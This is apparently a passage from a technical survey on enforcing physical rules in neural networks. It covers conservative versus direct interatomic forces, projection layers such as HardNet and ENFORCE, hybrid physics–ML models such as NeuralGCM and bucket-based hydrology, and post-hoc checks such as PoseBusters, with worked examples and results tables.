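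The learned conversion probably causes the remaining 1% of violations, and a different design could avoid them. If the network only chose between the two candidate temperatures and left the conversion to the formula, the layers would stay in order, because both temperatures have the same density. The design would also need to cap the density, since repeated increases could push it above 1,000, the highest density Daw's formula gives for any temperature.

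Some rules concern derivatives. In a fluid that can't be compressed, as much must flow out of any small region as flows in. In two dimensions, with velocities u and v in the x and y directions, this means that ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0. A network can satisfy the equation by predicting a single quantity ψ(x, y), the stream function, from which the program calculates

u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x

The sum is then ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any smooth ψ because the order of differentiation does not matter. For example, if ψ = x²y, the velocities are u = x² and v = −2xy, so ∂u/∂x = 2x and ∂v/∂y = −2x, which add to zero.

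### Forces from an energy

Molecular simulation offers the best-studied case of this approach. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms for a tiny interval of time, and repeats this for a very large number of steps. In nature, the forces follow from the potential energy V of the whole arrangement:

Fᵢ = −∂V/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the position of atom i. Physicists call such forces conservative, because atoms that return to their starting positions have gained no energy from them on the way. A network that predicts V and obtains the forces by automatic differentiation has this property for any weights.

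A network that predicts forces directly doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved. For example, it could predict a force in a plane with components (−y, x). On a circle of radius 1, this force points in the direction of anticlockwise motion, so each anticlockwise lap adds 2π units of energy. No energy function can produce this force, because that would require ∂Fx/∂y to equal ∂Fy/∂x, and here they are −1 and 1.

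Direct prediction is attractive because it is faster. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) report in *The dark side of the forces* that differentiation typically requires two to three times as much computation for a prediction and three times as much for training. In a simulation of liquid water with their own model, one step for 192 atoms took 19.4 milliseconds with conservative forces and 8.6 with direct ones. The direct version's force error was about 30% higher, but they note that direct models can catch up on larger datasets, partly because they complete more training in the same time.

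Bigi and colleagues simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. Direct forces heated it by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and useful simulations last for many picoseconds. ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct model that they had not trained on this water data, heated it about ten times faster. Conservative models showed only ordinary fluctuations.

A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds during the simulation, can remove the extra heat, but it has side effects. With a weak thermostat acting on each atom, the water was still 12.8 degrees too hot. A strong one cut the error to 0.1 degrees but slowed the diffusion of the molecules about fivefold, so a simulation had to run longer to explore the same range of arrangements. The extra running time more than cancels the gain in speed. A thermostat acting on the total kinetic energy disturbed the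 molecules less and got the average temperature nearly right, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold.

Data augmentation can teach a network rotational symmetry but not energy conservation, because no transformation of the input expresses the conservation rule. A penalty for breaking the rule is possible in principle, but computing it exactly takes extra evaluations in proportion to the number of atoms.

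Bigi and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps both kinds of force. Training starts with direct forces, which is cheap, and then fine-tunes the network's energy output so that its derivatives give accurate forces. In a simulation, the direct forces drive most of the steps, and every eighth step the program applies a correction from the conservative forces. If a conservative evaluation costs F times as much as a direct one and happens every M steps, the average cost per step is

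1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of a direct simulation. For their combined model, F was about 2.7, so with M = 8 the result is 1.21, in line with the slowdown of about 20% that they report. The simulated water was almost indistinguishable from a fully conservative run.

Later work has not settled which approach is better. *ADAPT* (2025) uses separate networks for energies and forces and reports that they find stable arrangements of atoms better than a leading conservative model does. The review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that direct models sometimes have lower errors on benchmarks and concludes that the choice depends on the application. Both positions fit the water results, in which a sufficiently accurate direct model could usually find a stable arrangement, but a long simulation with it heated up.

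Benchmark errors are a poor guide to how models perform in long simulations. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), ranking a series of fine-tuned models by force error on held-out data nearly reversed the ranking that predicted which models would remain stable in a simulation. Direct forces are also not the only way to save time, since *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reports faster simulations that still conserve energy. The case for conservative forces is strong for long simulations at constant energy.

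### Moving the answer to the nearest permitted point

Often nobody knows a convenient quantity to predict instead. The network can then produce a raw answer ŷ, and a final layer can replace it with the closest answer y that obeys the rule. Mathematicians call this a projection. For linear equations, written By = b, it has an exact formula. The task is to minimise ½‖y − ŷ‖² subject to By = b, so the Lagrangian, with one multiplier in λ for each equation, is

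½‖y − ŷ‖² + λᵀ(By − b)

Setting its derivative with respect to y to zero gives y = ŷ − Bᵀλ. Substituting this into By = b gives λ = (BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b), and therefore

y = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b)

Suppose three shares must add up to 1 and the network predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Then B is the row (1, 1, 1), b is 1, and Bŷ − b is the excess, 0.1. BBᵀ is 3, so the layer subtracts a third of the excess from each share. The result is 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267.

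If the true answer obeys the equations, this correction never increases the distance to it. For example, if the true shares are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the squared distance falls from 0.005 to about 0.0017. A single output can still get worse. Here the second share was exactly right before the correction and is 0.033 too low after it. The result also depends on units, because switching one output from kilograms to grams changes which permitted point is closest. A designer can weight the outputs differently in the distance, but someone has to choose the weights.

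An older alternative is to predict only some of the outputs and calculate the rest from the equations. For shares that must sum to 1, the network would predict 0.5 and 0.3 and the program would fill in 0.2. Beucler and colleagues used this method in a 2021 climate-modelling study. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) cite that study in *ENFORCE* when they warn that the method can make training unstable and reduce accuracy. The thermodynamic comparison by Pavšek and colleagues shows a similar weakness, with three of ten runs failing when one property was calculated from the Clapeyron equation instead of predicted. The errors of all the predicted outputs end up in the calculated one.

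Sometimes no single output can be calculated from the others for every input. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the example x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1. The y₁ term vanishes at x = 0 and the y₂ term vanishes at x = 1, so neither output can always be calculated from the other. Projection avoids this problem.

### Limits and inequalities

The formula for equations can produce outputs that violate other rules. If the raw shares are 0.02, 0.6 and 0.5, they sum to 1.12, and subtracting 0.04 from each to bring the total to 1 makes the first share −0.02. When several inequalities must hold at once, finding the nearest permitted point generally requires solving an optimisation problem for every prediction.

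Min and Azizan avoid this by giving up the requirement that the point be the nearest. Their layer handles rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u may all change with the input:

y = ŷ + A⁺[max(0, l − Aŷ) − max(0, Aŷ − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The brackets contain the amount by which the raw answer misses each limit, and A⁺ converts these amounts into changes to the outputs. If the first output must be at least as large as the second, a raw answer of (3, 5) becomes (4, 4).

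The formula moves each violated quantity to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. This can move the answer further than necessary. Suppose y₁ must not exceed 0 and y₁ + y₂ must not exceed 1. A raw answer of (1, 0) breaks only the first limit, and the nearest permitted point is (0, 0). HardNet instead keeps the sum at 1 and gives (0, 1).

In return, the layer is quick, and Min and Azizan prove that if the original network can approximate any continuous function, the network with the layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules.

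In one of their tests, they trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. They used no measured answers, and the loss was the quantity to be minimised. DC3, an earlier method, calculates some outputs from the equations and then takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities.

| Method | Value reached (lower is better) | Largest average violation | Time on the test set (ms) | Training time (s) |
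|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 | None |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 | 78 |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 78 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.61 | 3,607 |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.69 | 1,344 |

The plain network's low value is worthless because the network ignores the constraints. HardNet came within about 1% of the solver's result and was more than 170 times as fast, although it took about 17 times as long to train as the plain network. In another test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two obstacles. HardNet's routes scored 519 (lower is better) with no violations. A conventional safe controller scored 948, and a penalised network scored 480 but broke the safety limits.

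In a third test, networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with rules that excluded certain regions between −2 and 2. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, while the plain network's was 1.85 and the penalised network's 2.36. Much of this advantage comes from outside the range of the training data, where the rules gave HardNet information about the curve that was not in the data. The penalty applied only at the training points. A fairer comparison would also have applied it at unlabelled points across the whole range, as the 2017 lake study did.

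HardNet requires that some answer satisfy all the limits. It also requires the rows of A to be independent, so it can't handle more two-sided limits than there are outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of limits, including redundant ones.

### Curved rules

Many physical rules multiply one output by another. In a distillation column, for example, the amount of a substance leaving in a stream is the stream's flow times the substance's share of it. The permitted answers form a curved surface, so a single linear formula can't guarantee an answer exactly on it.

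Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's method, ENFORCE, replaces the surface near the raw answer with a flat one, projects onto that, and repeats from the new point until the violation is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the rule is y₁² + y₂² = 1, a circle, and the raw answer is (1.2, 0.5), which violates it by 0.69. The first step gives (0.955, 0.398) and reduces the violation to 0.070. The second gives (0.924, 0.385) and reduces it to 0.0012. After the third, the violation is below one millionth.

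*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* presents a similar layer, KKT-Hardnet. It solves the equations that any nearest permitted point must satisfy, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and treats inequalities with a trick that ENFORCE also uses. Let s be the remaining distance to a limit and μ the multiplier that pushes the answer away from it. Neither may be negative, and at least one must be zero, because a limit that the answer doesn't touch should exert no push. A single equation expresses all of this:

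μ + s − √(μ² + s²) = 0

The left side is zero when μ = 0 and s = 3, but 0.586 when μ = 1 and s = 1. The layer can then treat the inequality as one more equation.

The KKT-Hardnet paper's main test used the same distillation process as its comparison of penalty weights. The process is a simulated column that separates two refrigerants, with six equations for the flows and shares. The plain network had an average violation of 0.24 and fitted the data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. KKT-Hardnet reduced the violation to 2 × 10⁻⁸, but its mean squared error was 0.11, about three million times that of the plain network.

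A network that reproduces its data this closely also reproduces any violations it contains. The KKT-Hardnet paper suggests that the raw data may not satisfy the known physics. The simulations satisfied four of the six equations to within about 10⁻⁹, so the mismatch must lie mainly in the other two, which balance the amounts of the two refrigerants. When the layer enforced only the four equations that the data satisfied, its error was lower than the plain network's (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.9 × 10⁻⁴).

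Lastrucci and Schweidtmann later repeated the full test with the dataset supplied by KKT-Hardnet's developers. They also included a faster version of KKT-Hardnet.

| Network | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Prediction time (s) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 105 |
| KKT-Hardnet | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 0.29 | 38,631 |
| KKT-Hardnet, faster version | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 415 |
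| ENFORCE | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 | 391 |

In the rerun, the plain network's average violation was only 0.0002. The earlier figure of 0.24 therefore probably came from how the first experiment prepared its data or scaled its equations, so it is weak evidence that accurate networks break physical laws badly. Enforcing the equations in the rerun removed the small violation, but it made predictions about 60 times slower and slightly increased the error.

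Enforcement can also improve accuracy when data are scarce. ENFORCE learned a rapidly oscillating pair of curves from 100 points with an average error of 0.06%, compared with 0.34% for a plain network and 0.94% for a penalised one. In a test with noisy data and upper and lower limits, however, the penalised network had the lowest error, at 6.9%, compared with 7.2% for ENFORCE and 7.8% for the plain network. But the penalised network broke the upper limit in 4% of cases, while ENFORCE never did.

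In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) extend HardNet to curved rules in a similar step-by-step way. Repeating HardNet's formula unchanged can get stuck, because each step cannot change any quantity already within its limits, even if reaching a permitted point requires it. They therefore replace (AAᵀ)⁻¹ with (AAᵀ + εI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. This relaxes the restriction and shortens the steps. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero if the rules are smooth enough, a permitted answer exists, and ε is large enough.

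### Where these methods break down

A final layer can enforce a false rule, just as a built-in symmetry can. The KKT-Hardnet paper does this openly in one example, where a network must learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 under the rule y ≤ x. The data break the rule everywhere except at x = 1. The best permitted answer, y = x, has a mean squared error of 1.03 over this range. KKT-Hardnet's error was 0.99 on the validation data, compared with 0.03 for the plain network.

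Rules can also contradict each other, for instance when two measured totals for the same mixture disagree. In the formula for equations, BBᵀ then has no inverse, so the program fails visibly. The damped formula in HardNet++ always gives a result, and iterative methods usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so users of either have to check how far the result still violates the rules.

For curved rules, the final answer can depend heavily on the raw answer. In the circle example, the steps lead from (0.1, 0) to (1, 0), but from (−0.1, 0) to (−1, 0). At the centre, every point on the circle is equally close, so the method has no direction to move in. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's guarantee therefore holds only for raw answers already close to the permitted surface. Even then, a step can move a prediction further from the truth, so during training they apply the projection only when it improves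 the loss. As a result, the network often trains without it at first.

Each step requires solving a system with one equation per constraint. The work grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so twice as many take about eight times as long. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann consider up to about 1,000 constraints manageable. The extra time does not depend on the size of the network, so it dominates when the network is tiny, as in the distillation test, and may hardly matter when the network is large. The layer can be faster than a conventional solver. On problems with 200 variables and 150 curved constraints, ENFORCE took 0.14 seconds instead of 3.4 and came within 6% of the solver's result.

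The last difficulty arises in training. Developers could add the layer after training, but they usually train with it in place so that the loss measures the corrected answer. Some changes to the raw answer then have no effect on the loss. In the example with three shares, adding 100 to every raw output changes nothing after the correction, so the loss does nothing to prevent such a drift. An upper limit can block learning for some examples. If an output must not exceed 1, raw values of 1.2 and 12 both become 1, and the gradient is zero. Even if the correct answer is 0.8, training on that example can't lower the output.

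ENFORCE counters the drift with a penalty on the distance between the raw and corrected answers, which in one test halved the number of steps needed for a prediction. The penalty brings back a weight that someone has to tune, and in that test a poor choice reduced accuracy, though never below the plain network's. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand convergence less well when the final layer changes the raw answer a lot. A network that relies on large corrections should therefore be trusted less than one that needs only small ones, even if neither ever breaks the rule.

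## Combining learned models with simulators

A density rule or a conservation law describes one aspect of a lake. A simulator such as the General Lake Model also calculates how sunlight warms the water, how wind mixes it and how evaporation cools it. Rewriting all of that as a penalty or a final layer would be hard, so researchers connect the simulator to a neural network, usually in one of four ways. The table uses the lake as an example.

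| Arrangement | What the network receives | What it produces | Simulator needed for new predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on simulated data | Weather | Water temperature | No |
| Simulator output as an input | Weather and the simulated temperature | Water temperature | Yes |
| Learned correction | Weather, often with the simulated temperature | The simulator's error, which the program adds to the simulated temperature | Yes |
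| Learned component inside the simulator | The current state of the lake | A parameter or rate of change that the simulator uses in its next step | Yes |

The 2017 lake study gave its network the simulator's output as an input. *Enhancing predictive skills in physically-consistent way* (2021) describes a similar design for rivers, in which an LSTM receives the weather and the flow predicted by a process-based model. Such a network can keep the simulator's value where it is accurate and change it elsewhere, but it needs measurements to learn when to do each.

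### Correcting a simulator's error

Suppose a simulator's temperatures are 2 °C too high in summer and correct in winter. On a July day, the simulator gives 24 °C and the thermometer reads 22 °C, so the network's training target is 22 − 24 = −2 °C. On a January day, both give 3 °C, so the target is 0 °C. The network learns to predict a correction of about −2 °C in summer and 0 °C in winter from the date and the weather. If the simulator then gives 21 °C for a new July day, the corrected prediction is 21 − 2 = 19 °C.

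Subtracting the average error of 1 °C all year would leave summer predictions 1 °C too warm and make winter predictions 1 °C too cold. The network does better because its inputs distinguish the seasons. Learning the correction is also easier than learning to predict the temperature from scratch, since the simulator already accounts for most of the variation. However, the correction is specific to the version of the simulator used in training. If the developers fix the summer bias and keep the old network, the predictions for July become 2 °C too cold.

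Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, object that this method can't enforce physical rules, because the network predicts an error and not a physical quantity. For example, suppose the simulated temperatures are 20 °C at five metres and 19 °C at six metres. Corrections of −2 °C and 0 °C would change them to 18 °C and 19 °C, which puts heavier water on top of lighter water. A designer could prevent most such cases by applying the density penalty to the corrected temperatures, so the objection applies to the method without that penalty.

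### Pretraining on the wrong lake

Jia and colleagues preferred pretraining and tested it on Lake Mendota. They first ran the General Lake Model with its default settings for every day from April 1980 to December 2014. Its temperature predictions had an error of 2.95 °C. They trained an LSTM on these simulated temperatures, then continued training it on real measurements, a step called fine-tuning. In both stages, the loss penalized large mismatches between the heat entering the lake and the change in the heat it stores.

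The 8,037 training measurements came from the start and end of the period, and the 5,121 test measurements from the middle. Jia and colleagues kept a random 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the training measurements to imitate poorly monitored lakes, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average test errors in °C.

| Model | No measurements | 16 | About 160 | About 1,600 | All 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
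| General Lake Model, tuned to the measurements | 2.95 | 2.62 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 1.84 |
| LSTM | – | 4.62 | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| LSTM with heat penalty | – | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| LSTM with heat penalty and pretraining | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

With 16 measurements, the pretrained network did about as well as the same network did with 160 measurements and no pretraining. With 160, the pretrained network was more accurate than the simulator tuned on all 8,037. The benefit of pretraining shrank to 0.09 °C when the network could use every measurement.

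Before fine-tuning, the network was more accurate than the simulator that produced its training data. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the way the simulator splits and merges layers of water, which creates spurious temperature swings deeper in the lake. The network did not fully reproduce these swings. At a depth of nine metres, its error was 4.75 °C, compared with 5.33 °C for the simulator, but the network was slightly less accurate than the simulator at the surface.

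They also pretrained networks on simulations of lakes unlike Mendota. A network pretrained with Florida's weather had an error of 9.11 °C in Wisconsin before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 160 measurements reduced this to 1.76 °C, compared with 2.15 °C without pretraining. Changing the clarity of the simulated water made almost no difference after fine-tuning, but the shape of the lake mattered more. Pretraining on a simulated lake shaped like a martini glass reduced the error from 4.11 °C to 3.03 °C when there were 16 measurements, but did not help when there were 160. The simulations therefore seem to help mainly by teaching the network how water temperature responds to weather over time, and a few measurements can then correct the overall temperature level.

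The conditions in the experiment favored pretraining more than those in many real cases would. The random measurements were spread over more than twenty years, whereas a newly monitored lake might have readings from a single summer. The simulations also covered the weather of the test years, which would not be available for a forecast.

### Simulated data as physical knowledge

The second half of the 2025 survey by Watson and colleagues treats data as a form of physics knowledge. On this view, a network can learn physics from examples of many related systems without being given an equation. The survey connects this to multi-task learning, where one model learns several related tasks, and to meta-learning, where training prepares a model to adapt quickly to a new task. Pretraining on simulated lakes applies the same idea.

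Simulations can also supply conditions that are missing from the historical record. ACE2 is a network with 450 million parameters that predicts the global atmosphere six hours at a time. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2* that the network accurately reproduces temperature trends over the past 80 years, but that its response is not entirely realistic when sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide change separately. This is likely because the two rose together in the historical data. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) trained a version on runs of a climate simulator with different levels of carbon dioxide, so that it could learn the response from them. However, a network trained only to imitate a simulator generally inherits the simulator's errors, because there are no measurements to correct them.

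Even the historical version of ACE2 gets some of its physics from a simulator. It is trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Most "purely learned" weather models use the same data.

*RamanPFN* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses physics only to prepare a model's inputs, not to pretrain the model. It predicts the composition of samples from Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters light. The pretrained part is a general model for tables of data, and its weights stay fixed. Because a mixture's spectrum is roughly the sum of its ingredients' spectra, the method first splits each spectrum into non-negative components. It also summarises neighbouring parts of the spectrum together. These inputs reduced the underlying model's error by 13.2% across 129 prediction tasks, which is good evidence for physically motivated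 inputs but not evidence about training on simulated data.

### NeuralGCM: a network inside the solver

Weather and climate simulators, called general circulation models, divide the atmosphere into a grid. They solve the equations of fluid motion for winds and other large-scale features, and use rough formulas for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as cloud formation. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a model developed mainly at Google that keeps the equations and replaces the rough formulas with a neural network.

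1. An encoder converts the observed state of the atmosphere to the model's own vertical grid. It uses ordinary interpolation plus a learned correction.
2. The equation solver, or dynamical core, calculates how quickly wind, temperature, surface pressure and water change because of large-scale motion, gravity and the Earth's rotation.
3. A neural network looks at one vertical column of air at a time, together with sunlight, sea ice and sea surface temperature. It predicts the additional rates of change caused by clouds, radiation, rainfall and small-scale motion. Every column uses the same weights.
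4. The solver adds the two sets of rates and advances the atmosphere by a short time step. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the forecast date, when a decoder converts the result back.

In earlier hybrids, researchers usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into a simulator, where small errors could build up until the simulation drifted or became unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the solver in software that supports automatic differentiation, so they could train the network on the whole model's forecasts.

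A much smaller model shows how this works. Suppose a temperature keeps 90% of its value in each step, which is the known physics, and gains an unknown amount w, which is the learned part:

T(next) = 0.9 × T + w

If T starts at 10 and w is 0, the temperature is 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. If the measured value after two steps is 10, the forecast is 1.9 too low. After two steps, T = 0.81 × 10 + 1.9w, so raising w by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.19. The second step contributes 0.1 of this, and the first contributes 0.09 because the known physics multiplies its 0.1 by 0.9. Training uses this sensitivity to adjust w towards 1, where the error is zero, without needing a measurement of w itself.

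NeuralGCM does the same, but with a neural network in place of w and hundreds of solver steps. Its training forecasts start at six hours and gradually lengthen to as much as five days. Kochkov and colleagues found the gradual increase essential because early in training the model is too inaccurate for longer forecasts to be useful.

### The hybrid beside purely learned weather models

In forecasts for 2020, NeuralGCM and the purely learned GraphCast had the lowest errors over the first one to three days. NeuralGCM's forecasts were less blurry than GraphCast's, despite its coarser grid, and better preserved the balance of forces that governs large-scale winds. GraphCast's errors tended to be larger in years further from its training data, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. A version of NeuralGCM that produces many possible forecasts had lower errors than the ensemble of the European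 Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for almost all variables and lead times.

Two of the advantages claimed in 2023 have since weakened. Kochkov and colleagues wrote that purely learned models had not produced good ensembles or stable long simulations, but later ones have done both. According to *ACE2-NEMO* (2026), which couples ACE2 to an equation-based ocean model, ACE2 has remained stable for thousands of simulated years. NeuralGCM has needed extra measures to stay stable. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (2025) reports that all 37 runs stayed stable from 1980 to 2023, using a version that holds the average surface pressure fixed. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes training a rainfall version from several random starting points and keeping the most stable model.

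The rainfall version learned from satellite measurements of rain as well as from ERA5, and it predicted rainfall substantially better than ECMWF's ensemble. It also reproduced extreme rain and the daily rainfall cycle better than conventional climate models. The journal version, *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* (Hoyer, Kochkov and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first hybrid trained directly on rainfall observations. Its grid spacing of 2.8 degrees, about 300 kilometres at the equator, is still too coarse for most local forecasts.

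*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compares NeuralGCM with conventional climate models on 526 winter storms, the effects of El Niño, and oceans up to 4 °C warmer than today's. Warming of 3 or 4 °C is outside NeuralGCM's training data almost everywhere. NeuralGCM tracked the storms about as well as the conventional models but made them too large. Under warming, it simulated global changes in temperature and rainfall similar to theirs, but its results differed in the upper atmosphere.

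This is encouraging, since Kochkov and colleagues had found that the model departed from physical expectations at 4 °C. But the experimenters set the sea surface temperature, which determines much of the warming near the ground. Agreement with other models is also weaker evidence than agreement with measurements, which don't exist for such a climate. The equations may help here, since ACE2 responds unrealistically to separate changes in sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide, but the two results come from different experiments.

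Both kinds of model have the practical advantage of speed. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) used NeuralGCM to simulate the two months around the fires 1,000 times, each with slightly different starting conditions.

### Does a water model help a river network?

Hydrologists have tested more directly whether the physical part of a hybrid contributes anything. Their traditional models represent a river basin as connected stores, or buckets, for snow, soil moisture and groundwater. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) made such a model differentiable and used an LSTM to set its parameters. The combination was nearly as accurate as an LSTM alone. It also calculated quantities such as soil moisture, which help forecasters explain a flood to the public, for instance by showing that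 the ground was already saturated.

In some versions the LSTM sets new parameters every day, which gives it a great deal of control. Suppose a bucket holds 100 mm of water and releases 1/k of it each day. If k can be anything from 1 to 500, the LSTM can make the bucket release anything from 100 mm down to 0.2 mm that day. The water model still can't create water, but it hardly restricts when the water leaves.

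Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested how much the choice of water model matters. They trained hybrids on British rivers using three different water models: a conventional one, a single bucket, and a deliberately unrealistic one in which water passes through the slow groundwater store before it reaches the soil. The table gives median Nash–Sutcliffe scores over 669 basins for years not used in training.

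| Water model | Tuned separately for each basin | With parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Absurd | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

The LSTM compensated for nearly everything the single-bucket model lacked and for most of what was wrong with the absurd model. Even the hybrid built on the absurd model scored higher than the conventional water model alone, so a hybrid's good score is no evidence that its physical part is right.

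The conventional hybrid also failed more often, scoring below zero in 44 basins compared with three for the LSTM alone. In most of those 44, the water model also did badly on its own, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data. The hybrid, like the mass-conserving LSTM, can't simply give bad data less weight.

The conventional hybrid estimated soil moisture without any soil data in its training, which defenders of hybrids can cite in their favor. Its estimates had a median correlation of 0.86 with an independent reanalysis, but the absurd hybrid reached 0.85 and the single bucket 0.82, probably because soil moisture closely follows rain and evaporation in any model. Another research group had extracted soil moisture from the internal values of an ordinary LSTM with a correlation of 0.90, although they had to train a small additional model on soil data to do it.

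Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, tried to detect when the learned part of a hybrid model overrides the physical part. They measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal values, which is higher when the values vary more widely. If the water model fits the river, the LSTM should have little to do, and its entropy should be lower than that of an LSTM working alone. This held in artificial examples where they knew the true water model. Entropy separated good water models from bad ones in these examples, which accuracy could not do because all the hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly.

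The results for real rivers were less orderly. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined five basins closely, and in three of them every water model made the LSTM's task harder by this measure. In one of the other two, the absurd model had the lowest entropy of all. The LSTM could set some parameters to values at which they had no effect, or vary them so that a store's behaviour cancelled out. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a water model is realistic, and the researchers recommend also plotting the parameters over time to see which parts of the model the LSTM has in effect switched off.

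The best evidence for hybrids concerns extreme floods. In a follow-up study, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but that hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases and could predict higher peaks. A plausible reason is that an LSTM's internal values always lie between −1 and 1, so its predictions have a ceiling once training has fixed the weights of its final layer. The flow from a hybrid's bucket rises with the amount of water stored, so it has no such ceiling.

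*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) modeled 513 basins using the same mass-conserving units, arranged either as traditional water models or as more flexible networks. The two approaches agreed on whether a basin needed one water store or two in 386 basins, but they selected the same specific arrangement in only 173. This suggests that flow records alone may not be enough to identify the right physical structure. A minimum test of whether a hybrid's success comes from its physics is to replace the physical part with a single water store and check that the results get worse.

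## Checking and correcting the finished model

A modeller can also use prior knowledge after training, even without access to the model's weights. For example, they can check thousands of predicted lake temperature profiles against the density rule and score the model by how many break it. They can withhold each profile that breaks the rule, flag it for a person to examine, or correct it, for instance by replacing it with the nearest profile that satisfies the rule.

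| Use of the rule | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score the model | An estimate of how often the model breaks the rule on inputs like those tested | Any single new prediction may break it |
| Reject or flag predictions | Every prediction that gets through obeys the rule | Some inputs get no answer |
| Correct predictions | Every answer obeys the rule, provided the correction succeeds | The corrected answer may be wrong |

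### Measuring a violation rate

The violation rate is the share of tested cases in which a model breaks a stated rule, so it depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a model breaks the density rule in 1% of pairs of neighbouring depths, and each daily profile has 20 pairs. If violations occur independently, about 18% of profiles contain at least one violation (1 − 0.99²⁰). The rate also depends on how large an inversion has to be to count as a violation.

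A test that finds no violations also has limits. If a model breaks the rule in 1% of profiles, a random sample of 300 will still contain no violations about 5% of the time. So 300 profiles without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%, and only for lakes and seasons like those in the sample.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the violation rate, because test error depends on how close each prediction is to its measurement, while the rule depends on how two predictions compare. Suppose the water is 15.0 °C at five metres and 14.9 °C at six. A model that predicts 14.8 °C and 15.1 °C is off by only 0.2 °C at each depth but puts heavier water on top, which breaks the rule. A model that predicts 12.0 °C and 11.9 °C is off by 3 °C at each depth but satisfies the rule.

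### Impossible molecules with good scores

The best-known example comes from drug design, where docking programs predict the pose of a small molecule, called the ligand, when it binds to a protein. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their positions in the experimental structure is within 2 ångströms (Å), or two ten-billionths of a metre.

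*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) added a set of checks to this measure. The ligand must keep its chemical formula, bonds and handedness. Its bond lengths and angles may fall outside their normal limits by at most 25%, and the atoms of an aromatic ring must lie within 0.25 Å of a common plane. The ligand's energy may be at most 100 times the average energy of 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule. The remaining checks reject poses in which the ligand overlaps the protein or comes too close to it.

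Buttenschoen and colleagues set the thresholds leniently so that almost all experimental structures pass. A bond that is normally 1.5 Å long passes at any length from about 1.1 to 1.9 Å. The checks still changed the ranking on the Astex Diverse set, a standard collection of 85 cases.

| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Deep learning | 72% | 47% |
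| Gold | Conventional | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Deep learning | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Conventional | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Deep learning | 45% | 12% |

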